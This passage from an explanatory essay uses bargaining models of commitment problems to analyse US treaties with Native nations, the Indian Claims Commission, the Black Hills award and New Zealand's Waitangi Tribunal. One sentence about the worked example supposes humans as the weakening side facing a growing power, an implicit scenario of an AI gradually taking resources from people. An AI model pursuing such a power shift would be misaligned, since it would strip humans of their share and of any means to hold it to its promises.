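This figure depends on a breach leading to a fight. In Fearon's version, the weakened side would give in to any demand that left it 2.4, so the growing side could take 7.6 without fighting. The penalty would then have to be at least 7.6 − 4.4 = 3.2. A people that cannot credibly threaten to resist therefore needs a stronger guarantor than a people that would fight and probably lose. Fearon observes that the declining side also has a commitment problem, because its bargaining power would not collapse if it could bind itself to fight later rather than yield.

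The penalty must also be available when a breach occurs. Powell similarly notes that arbitration saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot ignore the award. If the growing side funds the enforcing body, appoints its members and can abolish it, a penalty that deters breach in the first year may no longer do so by the twentieth.

### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes a sudden change in strength, patient parties and a fight that destroys only a fifth of the yield. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time. The declining side fights if the first figure is larger than what it can expect to get by waiting.

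| Change to the example | Fighting now | Waiting, if the growing side sets the later terms | Waiting, if the growing side concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 3.16 | 4.96 |
| The growing side's chance of winning rises only to 0.35 | 5.6 | 5.68 | 7.48 |
| The discount factor is 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| A fight destroys half the yield | 3.5 | 2.35 | 6.85 |

If the declining side is impatient, it does not fight, because its losses lie mostly in the future. A more destructive fight does not guarantee peace, since the declining side may still attack if it expects none of the benefit from avoiding that destruction.

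The second row matters most for the history of treaties. If the growing side's chance of winning rose by 0.05 a year for eight years, the declining side would never do better by fighting than by waiting another year. But if the growing side set the terms, the declining side's share would shrink a little each year until it was only 24 percent of the yield. So the absence of war doesn't show that a bargain has held. In the American South, the balance of population took about a century to reverse, and under the model we would expect gradual dispossession there more than one early, decisive war.

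Land makes such a bargain harder to keep because it is a source of strength as well as the thing in dispute. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side grows stronger as it acquires territory. That side makes a series of small demands, and the other side would rather accept each one than fight. In the model, war comes only if a single concession would shift the balance abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. American cessions often followed this pattern. Each one brought settlers closer to the land the government would ask for next.

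Fearon suggests that, besides relying on a guarantor, the growing side could give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. In the worked example, if the growing side could keep its chance of winning at 0.55 or below, a fight would be worth no more to it than its 44 percent share. To do anything comparable, the United States would have had to hold back settlement, and it had trouble even evicting squatters. The arithmetic does not depend on who the two sides are, so it would be the same if humans were the declining side.

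### "Raid or Trade?"

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) uses an economic model to explain why the United States at first mostly bought Native land and later mostly fought for it. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the model has settlers and Native people with rival claims choose between negotiating and fighting based on their relative costs, so anything that lowered the cost of fighting, such as better weapons, made it more likely.

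The two economists compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to a summary by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, there were far more treaties than battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short account of the article, dates the end of the mainly peaceful period to about 1830.

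Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for themselves, or rely on a local militia, had good reason to negotiate because they bore much of the cost of fighting. A federal army shifted that cost to taxpayers. It also created "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare", according to a passage that Consortium News quotes.

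Their findings support the idea that a stronger party's respect for Native claims depends on how much it would lose by using force. They are weaker evidence for the commitment problem itself. In Fearon's model the declining side fights before the balance shifts, but in the American record the treaties came first and most of the battles came later. The slow change in strength could explain the early peace. To explain the later wars, one probably has to drop, as Anderson and McChesney do, the assumption that each side acts as a unit. Powell also considers the possibility that a faction in power may choose a war that leaves its country worse off if winning makes the faction more likely to stay in office.

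However, the army cannot explain the harsher treaty terms of the 1820s, because even Tierney's dating puts its creation in the 1840s. The counts of battles are also uncertain. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, a survey of the historical literature, gives more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the US Army, and adds that civilian volunteers and state units fought an unknown number more. If most of the missing fights took place in the early decades, when settlers relied on militias, those decades were less peaceful than they appear.

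A more serious problem is that a treaty could be the result of force. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object that "Raid or Trade?" treats free exchange and war as the only possibilities. Their own model has four stages:

1. The settlers choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settlement that disrupts food supplies.
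2. The Indigenous people choose how much to resist.
3. The settlers offer a payment for the land.
4. The Indigenous people accept or reject it, and rejection leads to war.

In this model, settlers use violence at the first stage so they can pay less at the third. Outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the payment. Eric Kades, a legal scholar cited in the paper, describes how settlement thinned out game and spread disease before the government made an offer. The sale that followed would appear as peaceful trade in a count of treaties and battles.

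Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis on American treaties, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. The Independent Institute reports that the United States had paid some $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century. These payments show that the government often bought land, but not that the sellers were free to refuse.

### Two reasons to renegotiate

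If a promise is unlikely to survive a change in the parties' relative strength, they might plan to renegotiate it. But people ask to reopen agreements for two reasons. Sometimes circumstances have changed so that the terms no longer do what both sides intended. For example, inflation may have reduced the value of a yearly payment, or a river may have moved away from the boundary it marked. At other times the terms still work as intended, but one side has the power to demand more.

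One test of whether a change justifies new terms is what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen it when they signed, with the strength they had then. If they had foreseen inflation, they would probably have agreed to rising payments. No one would sensibly have agreed to give up more land whenever the other side acquired a larger army. The discovery of gold in the Black Hills was a real change in circumstances, which might have justified paying the Lakotas more, but the United States used its strength to take the hills. Population growth is harder to classify, because a larger settler population needed more land and was also better able to seize it.

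To study how states plan for changed circumstances, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models two states that cannot tell beforehand how an agreement will divide its benefits. They find out by using it. They can commit permanently from the start, or they can make a temporary agreement, learn how it works and renegotiate before making it permanent.

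In Koremenos's model, a temporary agreement becomes more attractive as the states become less certain about its effects. It is less useful when there is a lot of "noise", meaning outside events whose effects the states cannot tell apart from those of the agreement, because they then learn little by waiting. Koremenos also assumes that bargaining is costly and that the states dislike risk. Renegotiation reflects only what the states have learned, not any change in their bargaining power.

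Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Its members adopted it for 25 years, with a review conference every few years, and made it permanent in 1995. By then some early worries had proved unfounded, such as the fear that the treaty would obstruct European integration.

In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of a 2016 book, Koremenos examines a random sample of 234 international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most have an end date, including over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, and 96 percent of the sample has some form of flexibility, such as an end date, an escape clause or a right to withdraw. However, these agreements are all between states, which can usually walk away or look for other partners, unlike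 a people living inside the borders of its treaty partner.

An end date can help two equals correct a mistake, but it can also serve a side that expects to gain strength and leave the weakening side with almost nothing. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a rising state gives up an opportunity when it agrees to terms that are costly to leave. It will therefore often demand a larger share of the benefits at the start, or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an expiry date. In the worked example, a 56:44 split that expired after one year would be worth only 0.56 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.72 to the declining side, less than half of what it could expect from fighting.

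### Do flexible agreements last longer?

Constitutions provide some evidence, since they are also promises made without knowing the future. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. Many fail soon after adoption. An earlier stage of the project put the average age of some 760 constitutions at 16 years, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Only 14 national constitutions, or 1.5 percent, have ever reached the age of 100, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, a later paper by Ginsburg and Melton.

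Some of this is beyond the drafters' control. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and identifies ambitious executives as a principal threat. A few unstable countries may also lower the average lifespan. *Book Review* suggests that it would probably be higher without Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic share.

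But the drafters' choices matter too. Elkins and colleagues name three features that help a constitution last: flexibility, detailed terms and the inclusion of many groups in making it. Their colleagues favour cases like Norway's constitution, which dates from 1814, to illustrate flexibility, because Norwegians have been able to amend it as the country changed. The procedure is deliberately slow. According to The Local, the members of one parliament propose an amendment, but no one can vote on it until after the next general election. The delay gives voters a chance to intervene and prevents a temporary majority from changing the rules at once.

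It is difficult to know how much of Norway's success comes from the amendment rule, since the country might have kept a worse constitution for just as long. A constitution can also survive for two centuries because successive majorities have rewritten the parts they disliked, so its survival does not show that any particular promise in it was kept. That flexibility could endanger a small people whose land rights depend on one of those parts.

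### Does planning to renegotiate weaken the first promise?

If both sides expect to reopen an agreement, they may take its current terms less seriously. The growing side can treat its promise as a temporary concession and prepare for the next round. The declining side may hesitate to give up land or weapons in exchange for terms that could soon disappear. Elections create a similar worry, because today's government may sign an agreement that its successor will not honour. Buisseret and Bernhardt start from this problem in their model of international negotiations in *Re-election and Renegotiation*.

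Koremenos replies that, when uncertainty is high, the alternative to a temporary promise is often no promise, because states refuse to bind themselves forever to an arrangement whose effects they cannot predict. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent from the start, but the states without nuclear weapons insisted on an end date and got one. Permanent terms also give each side more reason to haggle. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements. A promise with no provision for change is not necessarily firmer, since a party that finds it intolerable may break it. Koremenos thinks that states renege relatively rarely in part because they choose end dates and review clauses that suit their circumstances.

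The reply is convincing where the parties are uncertain about how an agreement will work, but it does not help much where both can see that one of them is becoming stronger. Much then depends on what happens if the new talks fail. If the old terms lapse, the growing side can refuse every offer and wait. If the old terms stay in force until both sides accept a replacement, the growing side has to offer something in return for a change, or break the agreement and face any penalty.

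Keeping the old terms in force also has a drawback, because the stronger party can block changes that the weaker one needs. A formula could have adjusted the Haudenosaunee's fixed yearly payment for inflation, but for changes that nobody foresaw, the weaker party needs a third party that can order a revision.

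## What could American courts and claims bodies repair afterwards?

For most of the nineteenth century, a Native nation could not sue the United States over a broken treaty. In 1855 Congress created the Court of Claims to hear money claims against the government, but in 1863 it barred the court from hearing new claims based on treaties with Native nations. From 1881 Congress allowed individual nations to sue by passing a special act for each. According to the Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* (1978), nations had filed almost 200 claims by 1946 and won money on only 29. The court dismissed most of the others on technicalities, and the claimants then had to ask Congress for a better-worded act.

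### The Indian Claims Commission

In August 1946 Congress created a commission to hear all the old claims. Any tribe, band or "other identifiable group" of Native people living in the United States could bring one, but individuals could not. The Act allowed ordinary legal claims and two new kinds. The Commission could revise a treaty on grounds such as fraud, duress, mistake or an unconscionably low price, much as a court undoes an unfair contract. It could also award money where the government had failed to deal fairly and honourably, even if it had broken no existing rule of law. *Lone Wolf* had left complaints of this kind to Congress.

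Most claims concerned land, and the Commission heard them in three stages:

1. **Title.** The claimants had to prove that their nation had long occupied a definable territory and that nobody else had used it, unless a treaty had already recognised their right to the land. Two nations that had shared a hunting ground could both lose.
2. **Value.** Appraisers estimated what the land would have fetched on the date the treaty took effect. The Commission compared this with what the government had paid. A payment of less than half the true value counted as unconscionable, and the claimants could then recover the difference.
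3. **Offsets.** The government could deduct "gratuities", meaning money it had spent for a nation's benefit without being obliged to. The Commission became stricter about these over time. In a 1957 case brought by the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches, the government asked to deduct $2 million. The Commission allowed $400,000 and, after a rehearing, nothing.

Awards depended heavily on the date used to value the land. In an opinion that the blog Turtle Talk posted in 2020, the Indian Claims Commission valued about 1.2 million acres in Michigan at 90 cents an acre, their average market value when the owners ceded them in 1836. Following Supreme Court precedent, the Commission added no interest except in the few cases that counted as an unconstitutional taking of property. Successful claimants therefore usually received nineteenth-century prices without adjustment for inflation. The government's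 lawyers had warned that interest could be costly, citing a case in which it came to $15 million on an award of $3 million.

Almost all of the 176 nations and bands known to the government filed claims. The Commission divided their 370 petitions into 617 dockets, or separate cases. By the time it closed on 30 September 1978, it had dismissed 204 dockets and completed 342 with awards, some of them still open to appeal. The awards totaled $818,172,606.64, close to the $800 million that the United States had originally paid for Native land, without adjusting for inflation. The total comes to about $545 for each of the roughly 1.5 million Native people counted in the 1980 census, before lawyers' fees of up to a tenth.

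The Commission could award only money. Tribes got land back only if Congress chose to return it, as it did in 1970 with 48,000 acres around Blue Lake in New Mexico, a sacred site for which Taos Pueblo had refused payment.

### A body for closing claims

Congress meant the Commission to be temporary, though it lasted 32 years. The Act gave claimants five years to file and the Commission ten years to finish, and Congress extended that term five times only because the cases were so slow. The Commission could not hear claims about events after 13 August 1946. Once it had reported on a claim, the Act barred any further demand arising from the same matter.

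Members of Congress openly wanted to settle the claims for good. Henry Jackson, who chaired the House committee on Indian affairs, complained in 1945 that "we are being harassed constantly by various pieces of legislation" and wanted the Commission to dispose of them. In 1961 a Senate committee observed that Native nations would resist any attempt to end federal supervision until their claims had been heard. Settling the claims would therefore help the government to end its relationship with those nations.

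The Act also provided for an investigation division, but the Commission hardly used it. The Commission worked as a court, with Justice Department lawyers contesting the claims. Of the eleven commissioners who served, only Brantley Blue was Native. He was a lawyer with Lumbee ancestors and joined in 1969. New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, by contrast, can inquire into what the Crown is doing now.

The claims process had lasting benefits that its founders probably did not intend. According to the Indian Claims Commission, it led some nations to hire permanent lawyers, and research for the hearings produced an unprecedented body of evidence about relations between Native people and settlers.

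### The price of the Black Hills

The Sioux had to bring their claim for the Black Hills several times. Congress passed a special act for them in 1920, they sued in 1923, and the Court of Claims dismissed the case in 1942. They took it to the Commission in 1950 and lost in 1954. They then persuaded the Court of Claims to have the case reopened, arguing that their former lawyer had left the record inadequate. In 1974 the Commission decided in their favour.

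By then the main dispute was about interest. The government had not appealed the finding that it acquired the hills through dishonourable dealing, so it owed their value. It would owe interest only if the Act of 1877 was a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The Court of Claims ruled in 1975 that its 1942 decision had already settled that question, although it doubted that anyone would ever find "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". In 1978 Congress passed a law letting the court reconsider the question.

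The Court of Claims found a taking, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion distinguished between two roles for Congress. As a trustee, Congress may convert a nation's land into other property of about equal value and owe nothing more. If it takes the land for its own purposes or gives it to others, it must pay. A court decides which Congress has done by asking whether it made a good-faith effort to give the owners full value. In 1877 the only compensation that could have qualified was a promise of rations, and no one in Congress had suggested that the rations were worth as much as the hills.

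The government asked the justices to presume that Congress had acted in good faith, as the Court had in *Lone Wolf*. Blackmun refused, because that presumption would hinder an honest look at the evidence. But he did not reconsider Congress's power to abrogate treaties, since the Sioux had not challenged it. The ruling protects only land that a treaty or other agreement had recognised as permanently a Native nation's. The Constitution requires no payment for land that a nation held simply by long occupation.

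The sums come from the opinion and from the judgment in the U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979):

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| The land, at its value in February 1877 | $17,100,000 |
| Rights of way across the rest of the reservation | $3,484 |
| Gold that trespassers took before the Act, without interest | $450,000 |
| Simple interest at 5 percent a year on the first two items, to June 1980 | about $88.4 million |
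| Total | about $105.9 million |

Interest made up more than four-fifths of the total, but the delay still favoured the government. Simple interest at 5 percent for 103 years equals less than 2 percent a year compounded. If the interest had compounded at 5 percent, the Sioux would have been owed about $2.6 billion by 1980. In 1926, the Supreme Court had refused the Cherokees' claim for compound interest.

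The valuation was also far below the price the Sioux had asked. In 1875 their leaders refused to sell the hills for less than $70 million, while federal commissioners offered $6 million. The Homestake Mine alone later produced about 40 million ounces of gold. The prospect of paying such a penalty a century later would hardly have deterred the government in 1877.

The Sioux refused the money because they do not consider the hills for sale. In 1980 the Oglala Sioux Tribe sued for the land itself, but the federal courts dismissed the suit because Congress had made the Claims Commission the only route for such claims. The Interior Department has held the money in trust and invested it.

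Nobody outside the government and the tribes can check what the fund is now worth. PBS (2011) put it at $1.3 billion. The highest published figure, more than $2 billion, comes from Weaver's undated introduction to the case, *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. The journalist Talli Nauman (2025) reports speculation that the interest was worth over $1 billion, and that the Oglala president had asked the department to refuse a media request for the accounts. Some estimates may include a second award of $43,949,700 for other Sioux interests that ended under the 1868 treaty (*Sioux Tribe of Indians v. United States*).

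The Sioux have continued to ask for land. Perez (2026) reports in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* that by June 2026 all nine tribal nations in the state had voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills. Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale* describes a campaign of several years, led by Native organisations, elders and tribal governments, to protect sacred sites and drinking water there.

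### How courts read treaties

In the Black Hills case, the courts set compensation for a treaty that Congress had plainly broken. More often, the two sides disagree about what a treaty promised or whether Congress ever ended the promise, and the courts have developed rules for both questions.

*Congressional Abrogation of Indian Treaties*, Townsend's 1989 Yale Law Journal note, summarises the rules American judges use to interpret treaties with Native peoples. Judges read a treaty as its Native signers would have understood it, resolve ambiguous wording in favour of the Native side, and interpret the text liberally for that side's benefit. These rules partly correct for how the treaties were made, since the United States usually wrote the text, in English.

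Judges also do not assume that a later statute has overridden a treaty. The Supreme Court worded the test for override in several ways before *United States v. Dion* (1986), where it required "clear evidence that Congress actually considered the conflict" with treaty rights and chose to abrogate them, though Congress need not say so explicitly. Dwight Dion, a Yankton Sioux man, had shot eagles on a reservation where an 1858 treaty protected hunting. The eagle protection statute did not mention the treaty, but it offered permits for Native religious use. The Court concluded from this that Congress had considered Native hunting and decided to restrict it.

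Townsend would go further and have the courts require both an express statement of abrogation and a reason that international law accepts for ending a treaty, such as a breach by the other side or a fundamental change in circumstances. This would give judges some power to stop Congress. The Supreme Court has not adopted the proposal, so a sufficiently clear statute still overrides a treaty, whatever Congress's reason.

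### Half the fish

In 1854 and 1855 Native nations around Puget Sound signed treaties that ceded most of their land to the United States but kept their right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. By the 1960s, non-Native boats were catching most of the salmon before the fish reached the rivers, and Washington State was arresting Native people who fished there. The state argued that the treaties gave Native people only the same opportunity to fish as everyone else.

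In 1970 the federal government sued Washington State on the nations' behalf. Judge George Boldt ruled in 1974 that the treaties entitled them to up to half of the harvestable fish passing their traditional fishing places, after enough salmon had escaped to spawn. The Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979. The treaty negotiators had used Chinook Jargon, a trading language with only a few hundred words, so the signers could hardly have followed fine distinctions in the English text, but they had been assured that they could go on fishing. The Court treated half as a maximum, which could be reduced if a nation needed less to make a moderate living.

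Non-Native fishers defied the decision, and the state's supreme court forbade its fisheries agency to carry it out. Boldt's court took over regulating the fishery for a time. The state and the nations later began to manage it together, and they now negotiate fishing seasons every year. The nations are entitled to a proportion of the fish, so their share adjusts to the size of each run, but it would be worth little if the salmon disappeared. The nations therefore went back to court over culverts, the pipes under roads that can block salmon from reaching their spawning streams. In 2018 an evenly divided U.S. Supreme Court left in place an order requiring the state to replace many of them.

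### *McGirt* and its limits

The rule on abrogation had its most dramatic effect in Oklahoma. The state had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sexual offences against a child. He argued that the state had no authority to try him because federal law reserves such cases for federal courts when the defendant is Native and the crime takes place on a reservation. The crime had taken place on land that treaties guaranteed to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s. Oklahoma replied that allotment and statehood had ended the reservation, and that the state had prosecuted crimes there for a century.

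In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks but had never passed a law ending their reservation, and that a long period of state control could not replace such a law. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to the Cherokees, Choctaws and several other nations, whose reservations together cover more than two-fifths of the state. Private owners kept their land, but the decision changed which governments could prosecute crimes on the reservations and raised questions about taxes and regulation that the courts are still deciding.

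Two years later, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court narrowed the effect. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), again by five votes to four, it allowed states to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a reservation is part of the state around it, so the state has jurisdiction unless federal law or tribal self-government displaces it. Gorsuch, now in dissent, thought this reversed the traditional presumption that a state needed permission from Congress.

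In *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), the Navajo Nation asked the courts to make the federal government assess the Nation's water needs and plan how to meet them. The Navajo treaty of 1868 set aside a reservation as a permanent home, and earlier cases had established that such a promise includes the water needed to live there. The Court refused the request, again by five to four. Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the treaty reserved the water but did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure it. Gorsuch replied in dissent that the government controlled the Navajos' water rights and should at least find out what they were.

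### Did the courts become a standing institution?

The fishing litigation is the best evidence that American courts could repair some of the harm. It gave the nations an independent judge, a procedure that has lasted half a century, and a steady share of a valuable catch despite the state's resistance. Treaty terms also stay in force until Congress clearly ends them, so the many obstacles that normally stop a bill help protect the treaties. If Congress does take land it has recognised as a Native nation's, the Black Hills ruling requires it to pay with interest.

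But the nations won the fishing case and *McGirt* against states, which are bound by federal treaties. The federal government supported the nations in the fishing case, but in the Navajo case it was the party refusing to act, and the nation lost. Another weakness is that the votes were close, so replacing one justice can change how much a treaty protects a nation. Courts also usually cannot rewrite the old promises they interpret.

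The courts are therefore a fairly good substitute for a standing institution in disputes with states, but a poor one in disputes with Congress. In a current Idaho case, for example, courts blocked a land exchange that would let the company Simplot expand its storage of phosphate waste near Pocatello, because the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes have treaty rights to the land. In December 2026, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho's Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026), the exchange was in a military budget bill before Congress. The tribes oppose the exchange, but Congress can approve it without their consent.

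## How does the Waitangi Tribunal work, and what has it achieved?

The Waitangi Tribunal can recommend remedies beyond the money that the Indian Claims Commission awarded, including the return of Crown land, an apology or a change in the law. However, the government can almost always reject its recommendations.

### From the Treaty to the Tribunal

Within a generation of signing the Treaty, the Crown was at war with some of the people it had signed with. Fighting broke out in Taranaki in 1860, after the governor insisted on buying land at Waitara from a minor chief even though a senior chief had forbidden the sale. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the centre of a movement that had united many tribes under a Māori king. Parliament then passed the New Zealand Settlements Act, which let the government confiscate land in districts it considered in rebellion. The government took more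 than three million acres, some of it from people who had not fought. It later returned or paid for about half, but the land or money often went to people other than the original owners.

The Native Land Court, which Parliament created in the 1860s, moved even more land out of Māori ownership. Its job was to replace customary ownership with titles that settlers could buy. Under an 1865 law it usually named no more than ten owners for a block, even where hundreds of people had rights, and the named owners could legally sell it. Survey costs, court fees and long stays in town during hearings left many owners in debt and pushed them to sell. Allotment later had much the same effect in the United States.

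In 1877 the ordinary courts refused to enforce the Treaty. Ngāti Toa, a tribe near Wellington, had given the Anglican church land for a school that the church never built, and Wi Parata, a Māori member of Parliament, sued the bishop to get it back. Chief Justice James Prendergast dismissed the case. He held that the Treaty was "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because Māori had no political body capable of making one. He added that courts could not question how the Crown had dealt with Māori customary title. His view of the Treaty went further than *Lone Wolf*, in which the US Supreme Court accepted that the Kiowas had a valid treaty. In 1941 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held more narrowly that Māori could enforce the Treaty in court only where Parliament had written it into a statute.

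Māori kept petitioning the government, and from about 1970 a younger, urban generation also held street protests. In September 1975 Whina Cooper, who was nearly 80, began leading a march from the far north to Parliament against further loss of Māori land. On 10 October, three days before the marchers arrived, Parliament passed the Treaty of Waitangi Act, which Matiu Rata, the Minister of Māori Affairs, had promoted.

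The Act created the Tribunal but allowed it to examine only what the Crown did from then on. Most of the marchers' grievances were about land their families had lost long before, so it could not hear them. Protest continued, and in 1977 members of Ngāti Whātua and their supporters occupied Bastion Point in Auckland, the remnant of a much larger tribal estate. They stayed for 506 days until the police removed them. The Tribunal proved useful on current disputes. In 1983 it supported the Te Ātiawa people of Taranaki, who objected to an industrial outfall near their fishing reefs, and the government changed its plans.

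In 1985 a Labour government allowed the Tribunal to hear claims dating back to 6 February 1840, the day the Treaty was first signed. The Tribunal now had to investigate nearly a century and a half of land purchases, confiscations and court decisions in every part of the country.

### The Ngāi Tahu claim, step by step

Any Māori person can file a claim, alone or on behalf of a group such as an iwi (tribe) or hapū (a clan within an iwi). Claimants must show that the Crown breached Treaty principles through a law, policy, action or failure to act, and that the breach harmed them or is likely to. The Act calls this harm "prejudice".

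Ngāi Tahu, whose territory covers most of the South Island, filed their claim in 1986, mainly because the Crown had not kept the terms of a land sale. Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown had bought 34.5 million acres from them, more than half of New Zealand, for £14,750. In the largest purchase, in 1848, it paid £2,000 and promised to reserve enough land for the sellers and protect the places where they gathered food. It then set aside only about 6,000 acres. Ngāi Tahu first complained in 1849, and several official inquiries later agreed with them, but none of this restored the land.

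Historians working for the claimants, the Crown and the Tribunal searched the archives. The Tribunal is a commission of inquiry, so it can order its own research and need not follow the strict rules of evidence. Elders can testify to what their grandparents told them, and the panel weighs that testimony alongside the deeds. Hearings began in August 1987 on a marae, a tribal meeting ground, near Christchurch and lasted about two years. A judge chaired a panel of Māori and non-Māori members, and lawyers for the Crown could challenge the evidence.

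The Tribunal reported in three volumes in 1991. It found that the Crown had repeatedly breached Treaty principles, above all by failing to reserve enough land. This prejudiced Ngāi Tahu because the land they had kept, about 36,000 acres, was too little for them to take part in the farming economy that grew up around them. The Tribunal rejected an argument that the sellers had kept the mountainous interior in the 1848 sale. It recommended that the two sides negotiate the main remedy.

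Ministers and their officials control negotiations, which are separate from the Tribunal's process. The Office of the Auditor-General's *How public organisations are fulfilling Treaty settlements* (2025) sets out the usual order. The Crown first accepts that there was a breach, often but not always after a Tribunal report, and the two sides sign terms of negotiation. Officials and the claimants' negotiators then agree on redress and draft a deed of settlement containing the Crown's final offer. The members of the iwi or hapū vote on the deed and on the trust or other body that will receive the redress. If they approve, both sides sign, and Parliament passes a statute to put the deed into effect. Claimants can also negotiate without waiting for the Tribunal.

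The Ngāi Tahu talks began in 1991 and broke down in 1994. The tribe went to court over Crown assets it wanted the government to keep available, and serious negotiation resumed in 1996. Members approved the Crown's offer in a postal vote, and the parties signed the deed in November 1997. Te Tari Whakatau's *12-Month Progress Report* (2026), from the office that negotiates for the Crown, dates the settlement statute to 1 October 1998, twelve years after the tribe filed its claim.

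Ngāi Tahu received an apology, NZ$170 million and a right to make the first offer when the Crown sells certain land. According to Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the tribe now manages assets of NZ$2.45 billion, and its registered membership has risen from about 29,000 to more than 90,000. The growth in assets comes from further payments under the settlement's relativity clause as well as from investing the original sum.

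Claims about current policy move faster. In November 2025 two groups, Te Kapotai and Ngāti Hine, asked the Waitangi Tribunal for an urgent inquiry into education reforms, including the removal of school boards' duty to give effect to te Tiriti. The Crown opposed urgency, but the Tribunal granted it in March 2026 and heard the evidence in April. It reported on the school boards on 30 October, still almost a year after Parliament had changed the law. It found that the Crown had breached the principle of partnership by acting "unilaterally and abruptly", and that the resulting confusion about schools' duties might be the most lasting harm. It recommended an apology and the return of the duty.

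### Why most findings are advisory

Parliament gave the Tribunal the powers of an inquiry, not of a court. Under New Zealand's constitution Parliament is supreme, so no judge can strike down a statute for breaching the Treaty. Most remedies also require public money, Crown land or new legislation, which ministers and Parliament control. The Tribunal's limited powers probably helped it get a wide remit, since a government has less to fear from an inquiry into its own laws if it can reject the findings.

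The government can also stop an inquiry by introducing a bill, because the Tribunal loses its authority over a subject while a bill on it is before Parliament. In 2025 the Tribunal was examining what the Crown planned for Māori health after abolishing a separate Māori health authority. A bill on the subject reached Parliament on 2 July, two days before the hearings finished. The Tribunal could not report until the bill became law a year later. It then found several breaches and recommended that the Crown reconsider a stand-alone authority.

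### The 1987 Lands case

The Treaty gained legal force through a dispute about selling public assets. In 1986 the government planned to move large areas of Crown land to new state-owned companies, which would run it for profit and could sell it. Iwi that had just gained the right to bring historical claims feared that the land would leave Crown ownership before the Tribunal could hear their claims. Parliament responded by adding a section to the State-Owned Enterprises Act providing that nothing in the Act allowed the Crown to act inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi".

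The New Zealand Māori Council, a national body, sued to stop the transfers. In 1987 all five judges of the Court of Appeal found in its favour. They held that the Crown would act unlawfully if it transferred the land without a system for checking whether each transfer would breach Treaty principles. The judges drew those principles from the purpose of the whole agreement, so they did not have to choose between its English and Māori texts. They described the relationship as similar to a partnership, in which both sides must act reasonably and in good faith, and held that the Crown must actively protect Māori interests. They told the two sides to work out the safeguards themselves.

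Parliament has since referred to Treaty principles in many other statutes, and the Tribunal has developed its own list. In *Te Tinihanga o ngā Mātāpono* (2026), it applies six: tino rangatiratanga, good government, partnership, active protection, equity and redress. The principles are flexible enough to cover situations nobody foresaw in 1840, such as climate policy and the use of Māori data, but critics can fairly object that the signatories did not write them.

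The Lands case left the older rule in place, so a court can enforce Treaty principles only where a statute mentions them, and Parliament can remove those references. In February 2026 the Cabinet decided to repeal some of these provisions and weaken others, so that officials would only have to "take into account" the principles. The Tribunal recommended that the government pause the reforms immediately and start again with Māori as co-designers. The government refused in August, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt treaty clause review* (2026).

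### An order that binds the Crown

The negotiations after the Lands case produced the one important exception to the Tribunal's advisory role. A 1988 statute lets the Crown transfer land to state-owned companies, but with a notice on the title that the Tribunal may order the Crown to take the land back, even from a later buyer, and return it to Māori. This is called resumption, and the Crown has to compensate the owner. Parliament extended the power to Crown forest land in 1989. The claimants and the Crown have 90 days to agree on something else before an order binds the Crown.

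In theory, this sort of penalty could hold a stronger party to its promise, because it does not depend on the goodwill of the government of the day. It should also help claimants in negotiations, since the Crown knows what may happen if the talks fail.

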